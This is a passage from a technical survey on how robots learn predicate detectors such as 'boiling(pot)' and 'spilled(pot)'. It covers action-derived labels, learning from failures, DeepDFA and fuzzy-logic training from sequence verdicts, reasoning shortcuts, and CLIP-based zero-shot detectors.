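Naming the action in a video is much easier than listing everything that is true in it, so Migimatsu and Bohg's method derives the labels from the action. If somebody picks up a cup, the cup was not in the hand before and is in the hand afterwards. An engineer writes the preconditions and effects of each action once, in PDDL, a standard language for planning problems. A program then uses them to label the images from before and after the action in every video that shows it.

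Preconditions can contain alternatives, and the program has to work out what is certain despite them. Take a simplified definition in which pick(cup) requires that the cup is not in the hand and is either on the table or in the sink:

¬in(cup, hand) ∧ (on(cup, table) ∨ in(cup, sink))

The program multiplies this out into disjunctive normal form, a list of complete alternatives joined by "or":

(¬in(cup, hand) ∧ on(cup, table)) ∨ (¬in(cup, hand) ∧ in(cup, sink))

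Each alternative i has a set sᵢ⁺ of propositions that must be true and a set sᵢ⁻ of propositions that must be false. At least one alternative held before the action, but the action's name doesn't reveal which. So the program keeps only what all D alternatives share:

ŝ = (s₁⁺ ∩ … ∩ s_D⁺, s₁⁻ ∩ … ∩ s_D⁻)

Migimatsu and Bohg prove that this is the largest set of propositions that the definition settles. In the example, the positive sets are {on(cup, table)} and {in(cup, sink)}, which have no member in common. Both negative sets are {in(cup, hand)}. The only certain fact about the "before" image is therefore that the cup is not in the hand. The effects contain no alternatives: the cup is now in the hand, and it is neither on the table nor in the sink. Adding a drawer that has nothing to do with the action gives these labels:

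| Proposition | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| in(cup, hand) | false | true |
| on(cup, table) | unknown | false |
| in(cup, sink) | unknown | false |
| closed(drawer) | unknown | unknown |

A more specific action name, "pick up a cup from the table", would also have settled the cup's two unknown positions in the "before" image, if the definition stated that a cup on the table is not in the sink.

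Let y(p) be the network's raw score for proposition p. The logistic function σ(y) = 1/(1 + e⁻ʸ) turns the score into a probability that p is true, and σ(−y) is the probability that p is false. Let s⁺(p) be 1 if the label for p is "true" and 0 otherwise, and let s⁻(p) be 1 if the label is "false" and 0 otherwise. The loss for one image is

CE(y, ŝ) = −Σₚ [s⁺(p) log σ(y(p)) + s⁻(p) log σ(−y(p))],

and the loss for a video is the sum for its two images:

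CE(y_before, ŝ_before) + CE(y_after, ŝ_after).

Suppose the network gives in(cup, hand) a probability of 0.2 in the "before" image. The label is "false", so the loss is −log 0.8 = 0.22. In the "after" image it gives 0.7 to in(cup, hand), 0.4 to on(cup, table) and 0.1 to in(cup, sink), which adds −log 0.7 − log 0.6 − log 0.9 = 0.97. The total, computed from the unrounded values, is 1.20. The largest contribution comes from the probability of 0.4 for on(cup, table), which is labelled "false" in the "after" image. For an unknown proposition, such as the one about the drawer, both s⁺(p) and s⁻(p) are 0, so the network's output does not affect the loss.

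The method requires more careful action definitions than planning does. A planner can use a definition of heat(pot) in which boiling(pot) appears only as an effect, because heating a pot that already boils does no harm. That definition is useless for labelling, because every label for boiling(pot) would be "true" and a detector that always outputs "true" would have almost no loss. The engineer has to add ¬boiling(pot) to the preconditions. Migimatsu and Bohg also recommend more descriptive preconditions when the alternatives have nothing in common and the action provides no labels at all.

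### Telling the network which objects are meant

The network's input must also specify which objects the predicate applies to. Migimatsu and Bohg do this with an ordered list of boxes drawn around the objects in the image. Given the spoon's box and then the cup's, the network outputs a probability for in(spoon, cup). Swapping the boxes gives the probability for in(cup, spoon). The network doesn't need the objects' names, so it can handle a pot that was not in the training data. At run time a separate object detector has to supply the boxes, and if it selects the wrong pot, the network evaluates the predicate for that pot instead.

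Cropping images to bounding boxes can leave out a spill. The network receives a close-up of each object and a crop of the smallest rectangle that contains all the boxes. For spilled(pot), both are pictures of the pot, and a puddle ten centimetres away falls outside them. An engineer could add the surface as a second argument, as in spilled(pot, hob), so that the rectangle also includes the hob.

### What the method achieved

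Migimatsu and Bohg tested the method on Something-Something v2, which contains 220,847 videos of people performing 174 everyday actions with objects. They defined 35 predicates and wrote preconditions and effects for 172 of the actions. They estimate that writing these definitions takes an expert about 30 hours, or four working days, at ten minutes per action. The definitions determine the values of only about a quarter of the 151 propositions, so the four days should be compared with a quarter of the 2,760 days of manual work, or 690 days.

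The four days don't include naming the action in every video or drawing the boxes, because other people had already done both for this collection. Someone with new kitchen recordings would have to do both too, although this should still take much less work than labelling every proposition.

The trained network reached a test score of 0.92. The score is F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R). No one had labelled the videos by hand, so it measures agreement with labels that came from action names, and any mistakes in those labels count as correct. The scores for single predicates are also very uneven:

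| Predicate | Share of labels | F1 | F1 with class weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| touching(a, b) | 16% | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| in(a, b) | 10% | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| far(a) | 8% | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| attached(a, b) | 4% | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| is-fluid(a) | 3% | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| deformed(a) | 1% | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| fits(a, b) | under 1% | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Average over all 35 predicates | | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| All labels together | | 0.92 | 0.92 |

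The overall score counts every label once, so the common predicates dominate it. Three of them (touching, visible and in) make up 40 per cent of the labels, and the network scores at least 0.89 on each. Is-fluid makes up only 3 per cent, so a network that got every is-fluid label wrong would lose only about three points of overall accuracy. The average over predicates, which gives is-fluid the same weight as touching, is far lower than the overall score.

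Class weighting multiplies the loss for rare predicates so that they have more influence on training. It raised the average from 0.60 to 0.65, but the network still found only a fifth of the fluids. Weighting also lowered average precision from 0.75 to 0.66 and cut the score for attached(a, b) by more than half. Lower precision means more false alarms, and one false alarm from a spill detector fails the whole run.

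Rarity only partly explains the low scores. Far(a) is fairly common but has the worst score, probably because it takes only one argument and so doesn't specify what the object must be far from. Fits(a, b) is very rare but scores almost perfectly. An engineer who finds a low score should check the predicate's definition before collecting more data.

Schenck and Fox ran into a more extreme imbalance. Most pixels in a pouring video are not water, and networks trained on whole frames from the start classified every pixel as "not water". They solved this by training first on crops that contained plenty of water and multiplying the training signal from non-water pixels by 0.1. Spills are just as unbalanced over time. If 100 ten-minute recordings include only one 30-second puddle in total, a detector that never reports a spill is right in 99.95 per cent of frames.

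To measure how much the missing labels hurt performance, Migimatsu and Bohg also built a small grid world of keys, doors and a chest, where a program can supply the value of every proposition. With 10,000 examples, a network trained on full labels scored 1.00 and one trained on partial labels scored 0.96. A third network, which received only the "before" or the "after" image of each action, scored 0.94 despite having twice as many examples. The loss never compares the two images directly, so pairs probably help because they show the same scene with opposite labels, which prevents the network from using the background to tell the images apart. With 100,000 examples, all the networks trained on partial labels reached a perfect score, but every action in the grid world succeeds and every picture is clean.

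These results date from 2021–22, and a newer network would probably do better on the same labels. The network that was trained on videos of people also guided a planner ten times a second while a robot put fruit away. Migimatsu and Bohg give no success rate for this demonstration.

### When the action fails

Labels inferred from action names are wrong whenever the action fails. In *Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration* (2026), around 5 per cent of a robot's actions failed while it collected data with magnetic blocks and wet sponges, mostly because it got an object's position or identity wrong.

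A neural network can usually tolerate 5 per cent of wrong labels if the errors are random, but failed actions produce systematic errors. If the burner doesn't light in one of every 20 heat(pot) runs, every image of a pot that should have boiled and didn't is labelled "boiling". Correct classification matters most for these images, because one of the detector's main uses is to check whether an action worked.

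The simplest remedy is to record whether each action succeeded. For *ConditionNET*, Sliwowski and Lee (2025) collected 406 successful and 138 failed runs of a person remotely controlling a robot arm to do tasks such as pouring and cleaning a counter. Their network takes an image and a description of the action, and predicts whether the precondition holds, the effect holds, or neither does. The last frames of a failed pour therefore don't have to be labelled as if the pour had succeeded.

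Sliwowski and Lee also train the network so that the difference between its internal representations of the "after" and "before" images matches the description of the action. They leave failed runs out of this part of the loss because the scene doesn't change as described. The network detected anomalies better than all the methods they compared it with. But its output indicates whether a pour has worked, not whether in(water, cup) is true, so a logical formula can't use it directly. They also suspend anomaly detection during the pour, when the state is ambiguous and water is most likely to miss the cup.

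Engineers can get the definitions wrong as well. *Bilevel Learning for Bilevel Planning* (2025) tries different assumptions about which actions make a predicate true or false, and trains a classifier on the labels that follow from each. Suppose it assumes that filling the pot and heating it both change boiling(pot) from false to true. If a recording shows the cook filling the pot and then heating it, the pot must be labelled boiling between the two actions, because it has just been filled, and also not boiling, because it is about to be heated. No classifier can fit both labels, so the error on held-out data stays high and the method rejects the assumption. *Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models* (2025) speeds up the search by having a language model propose the effects.

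*Recover, Discover, Plan* (2026) applies this idea to failures. After a robot fails and learns a recovery, the method looks for predicates that change only with the failed skill, the recovery or the skill that follows, and keeps those that a classifier can learn. This could find a missing condition such as "the burner is lit" without anyone labelling it, but it can't supply images of failures that never happened.

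### Finding examples of failure

The survey *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) reports that most robot training datasets lean heavily towards successful expert demonstrations, and that people often discard failed runs or label them only coarsely. This does little harm to a detector for boiling(pot), because every demonstration begins with cold water and so supplies negative examples. It is a serious problem for spilled(pot), because a careful cook can record hours of demonstrations without a spill, which leaves the detector with no positive examples.

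Some recent projects turn videos of successful tasks into examples of failure. *RoboReward* (2026) cuts some videos short so that they end with the task unfinished, and pairs others with commands that they don't fulfil. A vision–language model checks the new labels. Cutting a boiling video at minute 4 gives a good example of a pot that isn't boiling yet. Neither method produces examples of spills, because shortening a video of a clean hob or changing its command doesn't add water to the hob.

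*DenseReward* (2026) generates failures instead. Its 26,579 recordings come from real robots and simulators, and the data from one simulator contains 9,923 failures and 2,303 successes. The failure categories are collisions, misses, falls and jitter, and do not include spills.

Another approach is to replay successful demonstrations with disturbances, as Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) did in *Grounding Language Plans in Demonstrations Through Counterfactual Perturbations*. Their program picked two points on the recorded path and sent the robot's hand from one to the other through a random third point, or it opened or closed the gripper at a random moment. They labelled each whole replay as a success or a failure, and a network learned from these labels to recognise the stages of the task. If the robot drops a nut halfway and the task fails, the failure is evidence that it has to keep holding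 the nut. Harmless disturbances are also useful, because they add unfamiliar images to the successful runs.

In three simulated tasks, the network assigned 67 to 83 per cent of moments to the right stage. When trained without the part of the loss that uses success and failure, it assigned only 56 to 68 per cent correctly.

The effort of collecting labelled runs depends almost entirely on how easily the robot can start again. Wang and colleagues had a real robot arm move its hand through coloured regions on a table. A program could check each run and move the hand back, so they collected 2,000 labelled runs in two hours without supervision. They had no easy way to reset the scene for scooping marbles from a bowl, so people guided the arm through the failures by hand. Water is harder to reset than marbles, since someone has to dry the hob and refill the pot after each spill.

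Staged failures may also look different from accidental ones. *FailBench* (2026), a set of 2,197 labelled robot attempts for testing automatic judges, includes both kinds, partly so that researchers can check for a difference. It describes accidental failures as preferable, because they are the kind a robot in use will have, but expensive to obtain.

Real failures cause a problem when people record them differently from successes. *Rollout then Recycle* (2026) provides 50 demonstrations for each of 12 tasks, and 239 to 300 runs by trained robots, each labelled with its outcome. The successful runs end when the task is complete, but the failed ones continue until an operator steps in. A detector could score well by detecting that the robot has been idle, so the documentation recommends training on clips of matching length. Kitchen recordings would have the same problem if the camera kept running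 after every spill while somebody fetched a cloth.

### Questions the robot asks

A robot can also ask a person about the cases it is unsure of. In Li and Silver (2023), in *Embodied Active Learning of Relational State Abstractions for Bilevel Planning*, a simulated robot starts with a few demonstrations and one positive and one negative example of each predicate. It then asks questions such as "Is On(block1, block2) true?" For each predicate it trains several networks with different starting weights and averages their probabilities. If the average probability of "true" is P, the uncertainty is the entropy

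H = −P log P − (1 − P) log(1 − P),

which is greatest at P = 0.5 and zero when P is 0 or 1. The robot asks whenever H exceeds 0.05. With natural logarithms that covers every P between about 1 and 99 per cent, so it stays silent only when it is almost certain. Li and Silver also have the robot plan its actions to reach states it is unsure about, such as a block that half covers a target. In three simulated environments this consistently outperformed six alternatives.

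The robot in *Learning Perceptual Concepts by Bootstrapping from Human Queries* (2021) can ask for a yes-or-no label, a demonstration, or a hint about which features matter to a concept. For boiling, a useful hint would be that the water's surface matters and the colour of the pot doesn't.

By asking questions, the robot directs a person's effort to borderline cases, where labels are most useful. People also disagree about these cases, but Li and Silver assume an expert who never makes a mistake. If half the household said a pot with a few rising bubbles was boiling and half said it wasn't, P would stay near 0.5 however many answers the robot collected, and the robot would keep asking. A written definition helps here as much as it does with annotators. Li and Silver's robot also worked from exact positions and other object features, so their results don't show how many questions a detector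 that uses camera images would need.

Choosing actions in order to learn works poorly for forbidden events. To learn spilled(pot) this way, a robot would have to spill water on the worktop before it could ask about the spill. The engineer would need to prevent this and have people stage the spills instead.

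## Learning detectors from labels on whole sequences

The easiest way to label a recording is to judge it as a whole. Someone at the hob labels the recording "success" if the pot boiled and nothing spilled, and "failure" otherwise, without marking any frames or naming any actions. According to the formula, a successful recording must contain at least one frame in which the pot is boiling and none in which something has spilled. A program can therefore look for a detector whose outputs satisfy the formula on every success and violate it on every failure.

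*DeepDFA* (Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco, 2026) trains a detector from labels on whole recordings by connecting it to a logic layer. The detector is a neural network that outputs probabilities for each frame, and the logic layer uses the formula to turn them into the probability that the whole recording is a success. The whole computation is differentiable, so the program can calculate how a small change to any weight in the detector would change the final probability. It can therefore use a wrong verdict on a recording to correct the detector without any frame labels.

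### From frame probabilities to a verdict

In a deterministic finite automaton (DFA), the current state and the next symbol determine the next state. Existing software can translate any LTLf formula into a DFA. The DFA for the boiling formula has three states: "waiting" (the pot has not boiled and nothing has spilled), "done" (the pot has boiled and nothing has spilled) and "failed" (water has spilled). A recording is a success if the DFA ends in "done".

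DeepDFA reads one symbol per frame, so the engineer has to turn combinations of propositions into frame types. Two propositions can combine in four ways, but once water has spilled it makes no difference whether the pot is boiling. Three symbols are enough: "idle" for neither, "boiling" for boiling without a spill, and "spilled" for any frame with water outside the pot. They move the automaton as follows:

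| Symbol read | From waiting | From done | From failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| idle | waiting | done | failed |
| boiling | done | done | failed |
| spilled | failed | failed | failed |

The program stores each row as a matrix T[j] of zeros and ones, where j is the symbol. Since the detector gives only probabilities, the program keeps a belief q, a list of the probabilities of the three states. After frame i the belief is

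q⁽ⁱ⁾ = Σⱼ pⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾ (q⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ T[j]),

where pⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾ is the detector's probability that frame i shows symbol j. In other words, the program works out where the belief would go under each symbol and takes the average, weighted by the detector's probabilities. If w, d and f are the probabilities of "waiting", "done" and "failed", the new values are

w′ = p_idle w,
d′ = (p_idle + p_boiling) d + p_boiling w,
f′ = f + p_spilled (w + d).

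Here is the calculation for a recording of three frames:

| Frame | p_idle | p_boiling | p_spilled | waiting | done | failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.689 | 0.271 |

The recording is a success with probability 0.689. The loss is −log 0.689 = 0.37 if the person's verdict was "success" and −log 0.311 = 1.17 if it was "failure". Training changes the detector's weights to lower the loss but keeps the matrices fixed, because the formula is known.

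Moving 0.01 of probability from "idle" to "boiling" in frame 3, the frame that already looks most like boiling, raises the success probability by 0.004. The same move in frame 1 raises it by only 0.0005, so frame 3 gets a correction eight times as large. When the verdict is "success", training therefore tends to reinforce the detector's initial estimate of which frame shows boiling, even if that estimate was wrong.

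An earlier method, *Neural Reward Machines* (Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco, 2024), uses nearly the same update. It attaches a reward to each state of the automaton and trains the detector to predict the reward at every step. These rewards give much more information about when something changed than a single label at the end of the sequence, but a person or system has to supply them.

### Digits and surveillance video

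Umili and colleagues tested DeepDFA on sequences of handwritten zeros and ones from the MNIST image dataset. The formulas came from templates such as "if a happens, b must follow" in Declare, a set of templates for business processes. Each training sequence had one to five images and one label, and each test sequence had 10 or 15 images. DeepDFA classified more sequences correctly than networks that weren't given the formula, and slightly more than NeSyA, which also passes probabilities through an automaton.

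The averages exclude the three runs in every ten with the lowest training accuracy, so they don't show how often training goes wrong. They also measure how many verdicts are correct, not how many digits are recognised correctly.

The other test used real video from CAVIAR, a collection of staged surveillance recordings in which people walk about, meet and move together. The detector classified each of two people as inactive, active, walking or running, and the automaton turned this into "meeting", "moving" or "no event". Nine propositions could combine in 512 ways, but a person can't walk and run at once, so 32 symbols were enough. At their best learning rates, DeepDFA and NeSyA both reached an F1 of 0.85, and the best network without an automaton reached 0.78.

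This is weak evidence for whole-recording labels. The experiment used only eight training sequences and three test sequences, and the scores varied widely from run to run. More importantly, every training frame had an event label. The collection also supplied the boxes around the people.

### Evaluating the formula without an automaton

In the worst case, the size of the automaton grows double-exponentially with the length of the formula. *Time to Reason* (Andreoni, Buliga and colleagues, 2026) avoids building the automaton by evaluating the formula directly in fuzzy logic, where a proposition has a degree of truth between 0 and 1. "Eventually" becomes a long chain of "or" over the frames, and "always" becomes a long chain of "and".

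There are several ways to define "and" and "or" for such numbers. The last three columns apply each definition to the three frames from the earlier calculation:

| Version | a and b | a or b | F boiling | G ¬spilled | Whole formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | ab | a + b − ab | 0.892 | 0.729 | 0.650 |
| Gödel | min(a, b) | max(a, b) | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Łukasiewicz | max(a + b − 1, 0) | min(a + b, 1) | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

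The Product value is slightly below the automaton's 0.689. It comes from multiplying the two halves as if they were independent, although a frame that shows "boiling" can't also show "spilled".

The choice matters far more in training. Under the Gödel version, the result depends only on the 0.8 for "boiling" in frame 3, so training corrects only that number. Under the Łukasiewicz version, the probabilities of boiling add up to 1.3, which is over the cap of 1, so training corrects none of them. Under the Product version, training corrects every frame.

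Andreoni and colleagues built a test with three images at each step, showing either digits or items of clothing, and again gave only the verdict on each sequence. They made the task harder by joining up to four Declare patterns, each of which added two classes of image. These are the average percentages over ten runs in each of four settings:

| | 2 classes | 4 classes | 6 classes | 8 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
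| Product, images recognised | 99.9 | 97.7 | 93.3 | 89.2 |
| Product, correct verdicts | 99.9 | 98.9 | 97.0 | 96.0 |
| Gödel, images recognised | 99.9 | 62.2 | 32.1 | 19.9 |
| Gödel, correct verdicts | 99.9 | 90.0 | 88.6 | 86.2 |
| Łukasiewicz, images recognised | 94.9 | 64.0 | 49.2 | 37.6 |
| Łukasiewicz, correct verdicts | 96.6 | 90.6 | 89.3 | 87.7 |

The Product version was about as accurate as NeSyA and an older fuzzy automaton, and much faster. The comparison did not include DeepDFA. With eight classes and short sequences, the Product version's logic took at most 0.07 seconds per pass through the training data, compared with 5 to 10 seconds for NeSyA. When the sequences had 200 steps, it took 1.6 seconds compared with 33, and the Product version recognised 95.6 per cent of images, compared with 95.0 per cent for NeSyA. This speed is a strong argument for skipping the automaton when formulas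 are long. The saving hardly matters for the boiling formula, which needs only three states.

### Right verdicts from a wrong detector

With eight classes, the Gödel version gave the right verdict on 86 per cent of sequences but recognised only a fifth of the images. Unbalanced labels may explain part of this gap, since a program can score well by always giving the more common verdict. Checking only the verdicts would have made the detector seem far better than it was.

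Training can also produce a wrong detector through a reasoning shortcut, which is a wrong assignment of meanings to symbols that still gives the right answer on every training example. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. The car can learn a "red light" detector that also fires for pedestrians, and it will still stop whenever it should. The mistake becomes dangerous when someone adds a rule that the car may drive on in an emergency if no pedestrian is in the road.

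The formal definition in *Neural Reward Machines* treats a shortcut as a renaming. Let P be the set of symbols, sg\*(d) the true sequence of symbols in recording d, and φ the function that gives the formula's verdict on a sequence. A map α from P to P replaces each true symbol with the one that the detector outputs. The map fits the data set D if

φ(α(sg\*(d))) = φ(sg\*(d)) for every d in D.

The identity map, which leaves every symbol unchanged, always fits the data. Any other map that fits is a reasoning shortcut. With n symbols there are nⁿ maps to check, and the data rule out every shortcut if and only if the identity is the only map that fits.

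The boiling task has three symbols and therefore 27 maps. Suppose that every recording starts with idle water and reaches boiling, and that the failures then end in a spill. The formula only asks whether the pot ever boiled and whether anything ever spilled, so the order of the frames doesn't matter. The recordings eliminate maps as follows:

| True frames in the recording | Verdict | Maps that don't fit | Eliminated | Left |
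|---|---|---|---|---|
| idle, boiling | success | Idle or boiling frames become "spilled", which would make the run a failure | 15 | 12 |
| idle, boiling | success | Idle and boiling frames both become "idle", so the pot never boils | 3 | 9 |
| idle, boiling, spilled | failure | Spilled frames become "idle" or "boiling", which would make the run a success | 6 | 3 |

The first row eliminates 15 maps because five of the nine ways to rename idle and boiling frames use "spilled", and each leaves three choices for spilled frames. All three surviving maps label spilled frames correctly. One is the identity, another swaps "idle" and "boiling", and the third labels both kinds of frame "boiling". A robot using either wrong map would switch the burner off as soon as it had switched it on.

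More recordings of the same kind would not distinguish between the three maps, even if they were held out for testing, because all three maps classify every such recording correctly. Gleyzer's grid classifier, which marked every square on the route green, had the same problem.

Adding one recording in which the water never boils, labeled as a failure, rules out both wrong maps and leaves only the identity. The recording contains only idle frames, which both wrong maps turn into "boiling", so they predict a success.

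Real detectors have more freedom than this, because a network can treat idle frames differently from one another. Suppose it can distinguish cold water from hot water that isn't boiling yet. Four frame types and three symbols give 81 maps, and the original successes and failures leave seven of them. If the extra failure shows a pot on a cold hob, it shows only that cold water isn't boiling. Three maps remain, and two of them label hot, still water "boiling", as the detector in the 85 °C example did. The added failure has to be a near miss, such as a pot that someone took off the burner just before it boiled. That recording contains both cold and hot water, and leaves only the intended map.

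Some shortcuts remain no matter how much data is available. In one task from *Neural Reward Machines*, an agent in a grid world has to visit a pickaxe, a door and some lava in any order. Swapping the names of these three never changes whether a recording satisfies the task, and neither does confusing a gem with an empty cell. As a result, 6 × 4 = 24 mappings from true symbols to predicted ones, including the correct one, fit the labels on every possible recording.

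Umili and colleagues wrote an algorithm to find such maps before any training. It tries each map on short sequences, discards it at the first wrong result, and lengthens only the sequences that could still change the outcome. Tasks with five symbols have 3,125 possible maps. The algorithm found that an average of 27.3 always fit when the tasks only required visits, and an average of 6 when the tasks also had forbidden cells. It took under a second, while checking every map by brute force took about seven minutes. An engineer could run it on a new formula before recording anything. The boiling formula would pass, since three kinds of recording are enough to rule out every map except the identity.

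### What it costs to remove a shortcut

According to Marconato and colleagues, whether a model can avoid shortcuts depends on the structure of the formula, the coverage of the training data, the kinds of function the network can learn, and the loss. A better way of connecting the network to the logic isn't enough by itself to prevent shortcuts.

The most direct remedy is to label some frames. In the 27-map example, a single frame labelled "idle" eliminates both wrong maps. A real detector needs labelled frames from every stage it might confuse, especially hot water just before it boils. For this task, labelling takes hardly any extra effort, because a person who watches a recording to give a verdict can also note when the water started to boil. Verdicts alone make more sense when the vocabulary is large, or when they are available without extra work, for example because customers complain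 about lukewarm tea.

Sometimes the engineer can add a fact to the formula instead. If every recording starts with cold water, the formula can become

¬boiling(pot) ∧ F boiling(pot) ∧ G ¬spilled(pot).

The first part has no time operator, so it applies only to the first frame. It eliminates both wrong maps in the 27-map example without any new recordings. But it doesn't cover hot water, and it would harm learning if some recordings started with a pot already boiling.

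Another option is to train one detector on several tasks that share predicates. Green tea needs water that is hot but hasn't boiled, so its formula could be G ¬boiling(pot) ∧ G ¬spilled(pot). Successful recordings of that task contain many of the near-miss frames that the boiling task lacks. The engineer has to write a second formula and collect demonstrations for it. The second task helps only if it breaks a symmetry in the first, which another task that requires the pot to boil without spilling would not do.

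More varied failures help for the reasons already given. Each near miss for boiling takes only a few minutes to record, because someone just has to take the pot off early. Spills take longer because someone has to mop up. Spills also need their own near misses. If a hand with a cloth appears only in failed recordings, the detector can learn to detect the cloth instead of the spill, so some successful recordings should show a person wiping a dry hob.

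A model's probabilities can also show that the data haven't settled the meaning of a symbol. One way to get such probabilities is to average several detectors, as Li and Silver's robot does. If the detectors are spread evenly over the three surviving maps, the average gives "boiling" a probability of two-thirds on both idle and boiling frames, and gives "spilled" a probability of 1 on spilled frames. The engineer can then see that the spill labels are fine and the boiling labels need work. Averaging takes several times as much computation, and it fails if all the detectors learn the same shortcut. Even when it locates the problem, someone still has to label frames or record a near miss to fix it. Marconato and colleagues consider it an open problem to design effective remedies that don't need much annotation.

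### From digits to a pot on a hob

In the image tests, each step shows a separate, clean picture of a handwritten digit that belongs to exactly one class. In a kitchen video, water passes through intermediate stages as it heats, and consecutive frames differ only slightly. The shortcut between hot and boiling water comes from this continuity, so tests on digits can't show how often it would occur.

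Kitchen recordings are also longer. At one frame per second, a ten-minute recording has 600 frames. An untrained detector that gives each symbol a probability of one-third would assign a probability of (2/3)⁶⁰⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁶, to there being no spill. This rounds to zero in standard 32-bit arithmetic, so computing the loss for a successful recording means taking the logarithm of zero. The engineer can avoid this by computing with logarithms throughout. Taking one frame every ten seconds would also work, but it could miss a splash that boils away in two seconds.

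Andreoni and colleagues used artificial sequences so that they could control sequence length and formula complexity. They know of no real-world dataset with LTLf verdicts that is large enough for their tests. Until someone builds one, the accuracies above are evidence that the mathematics works, but they are little help in estimating how many kitchen recordings a boiling detector would need.

### Learning the symbols while learning to act

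In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and learns from the rewards that follow. In *Neural Reward Machines*, the agent is given the automaton for its task but isn't told what the symbols look like. It moves around a small grid world and records its observation (an image or its coordinates) and reward at each step. At regular intervals, the program trains the detector on these records. The current observation doesn't show which items the agent has already visited, so the agent chooses its actions based on both the observation and the belief over the automaton's states.

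The agents collected nearly as much reward as agents with the true labelling function, and much more than networks that learned from rewards alone. But the agent received a higher reward with each step of progress towards the goal. In the later *DeepDFA* experiments, Umili and colleagues also tried rewarding only the final outcome. On tasks without forbidden cells, the agents then did only slightly better than networks that learned from rewards alone. On tasks with forbidden cells, they still did clearly better than those networks and about as well as agents with the true labelling function, but both kinds of agent learned only to avoid the forbidden cells and never to complete the task. A penalty is easy to trace to the image that caused it because it arrives as soon as the agent enters a forbidden cell, while a reward at the end could be due to anything along the way.

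Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization*, get around this with several formulas that share one detector. Their agent trains on tasks from a set of 10,000 formulas and receives 1 for completing a task, −1 for making it impossible, and 0 until then. A symbol that one task leaves ambiguous usually has a distinct role in another. They tested the agent in a grid world and on a continuous plane with coloured zones, and moved the items or zones at random for every attempt. These are the average total rewards, where 1 is perfect:

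| Task | Learned detector | True labels given | Earlier method without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, ordered visits | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.951 |
| Grid, longer sequences than in training | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.430 |
| Grid, with a forbidden item | 0.990 | 0.992 | 0.031 |
| Plane, ordered visits | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.903 |
| Plane, with a forbidden zone | −0.008 | 0.002 | −0.012 |

In the grid world, the agent did almost as well with a learned detector as with the true labels. On the plane with a forbidden zone, the detector was more than 95 per cent accurate, but every method failed, including the one with true labels, so perception wasn't the obstacle.

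Every symbol in these experiments refers to the agent's location. Pannacci and colleagues leave symbols with other meanings, which would include "boiling", to future work. The simulator also has access to the true symbols and computes each reward from them. In a kitchen, the reward for each attempt would have to come from a person or an extra sensor. The detector in the grid world needed up to a million frames to converge. At ten frames per second, that is about 28 hours of continuous attempts, not counting the time to refill the pot and dry the hob.

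## Using a pretrained vision–language model as the detector

A detector trained from scratch has to learn what boiling water looks like from the robot's own recordings. A vision–language model (VLM) has already learned from huge numbers of captioned pictures, so an engineer can try it before labelling any frames. One way to use a VLM as a detector is to measure how well an image matches a phrase such as "boiling water". The other is to give the image and a question such as "Is the water boiling?" to a model that answers in text.

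### Scoring an image against a sentence

CLIP, the best-known model for matching images with text, consists of two networks trained together on images and their captions. One network turns an image into a vector v, which is a list of numbers, and the other turns a sentence into a vector q with the same number of entries. Both vectors have length 1, so their dot product v·q is the cosine of the angle between them. This cosine measures similarity and should be larger the better the sentence fits the image.

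A single similarity is hard to interpret, so engineers often compare the image with both a sentence and its opposite. If a is the image's similarity to "boiling water" and b its similarity to "not boiling water", CLIP's usual rule gives the first sentence the probability σ(c(a − b)), where σ is the logistic function and c is a fixed scale of about 100. With a = 0.27 and b = 0.26, the probability is σ(1) = 0.73, compared with 0.5 if the similarities were equal. This sensitivity to small differences helps explain why the wording of the sentences matters so much.

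Kanazawa, Kawaharazuka and colleagues (2023), in *Recognition of Heat-Induced Food State Changes by Time-Series Use of Vision-Language Model*, tested this on a pot of water, which they filmed with the camera of a wheeled robot called PR2. They tried four pairs of sentences, on images of the whole pot and on images cropped to its contents. For each pair they fitted a straight line to the probability of "boiling" over time. These are the slopes:

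| Sentence and its opposite | Whole pot | Contents only |
|---|---|---|
| "Boiling water" / "Not boiling water" | 0.00175 | 0.00233 |
| "Boiling and bubbling water" / "Not boiling liquid water" | 0.00331 | 0.00082 |
| "Water that is boiling" / "Water that is not boiling" | 0.00089 | −0.00104 |
| "Water that is boiling and bubbling" / "Water that is not boiling and liquid" | 0.00202 | −0.00002 |

The third pair has a negative slope on the cropped images, so the probability of "Water that is boiling" fell as the water came to the boil. Rewording this as "Boiling water" gave the best result for those images.

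Kanazawa and colleagues kept the pair with the steepest slope for each kind of image. They set the threshold to the smoothed probability at the moment a person judged that the water had boiled. The detector that looked at the whole pot made errors too small to matter for making tea. It was 1.6 seconds off on a new recording at the same heat, and 6.5 seconds late at a different heat setting, where the water took 136 seconds to boil instead of 88.

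The detector based only on the contents fired more than 45 seconds too early on both recordings. Its sentence pair had a fairly steep slope, so a steep slope on one recording doesn't reliably predict timing on the next. Fitting a straight line also favors a score that rises steadily from the start, whereas water looks much the same for most of the time and then churns.

### Forty phrases for boiling water

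The same laboratory at the University of Tokyo then moved from searching for one right sentence to combining many phrases. In *Continuous Object State Recognition for Cooking Robots Using Pre-Trained Vision-Language Models*, Kawaharazuka, Kanazawa and colleagues (2024) wrote up to 50 phrases for each change they wanted to detect and used a program to set the weight of each. For water, they wrote 40 phrases by combining two patterns ("boiling water in the pot" and "water that is boiling in the pot") with "boiling" or "boiled", the presence or absence of "not", and five choices of article.

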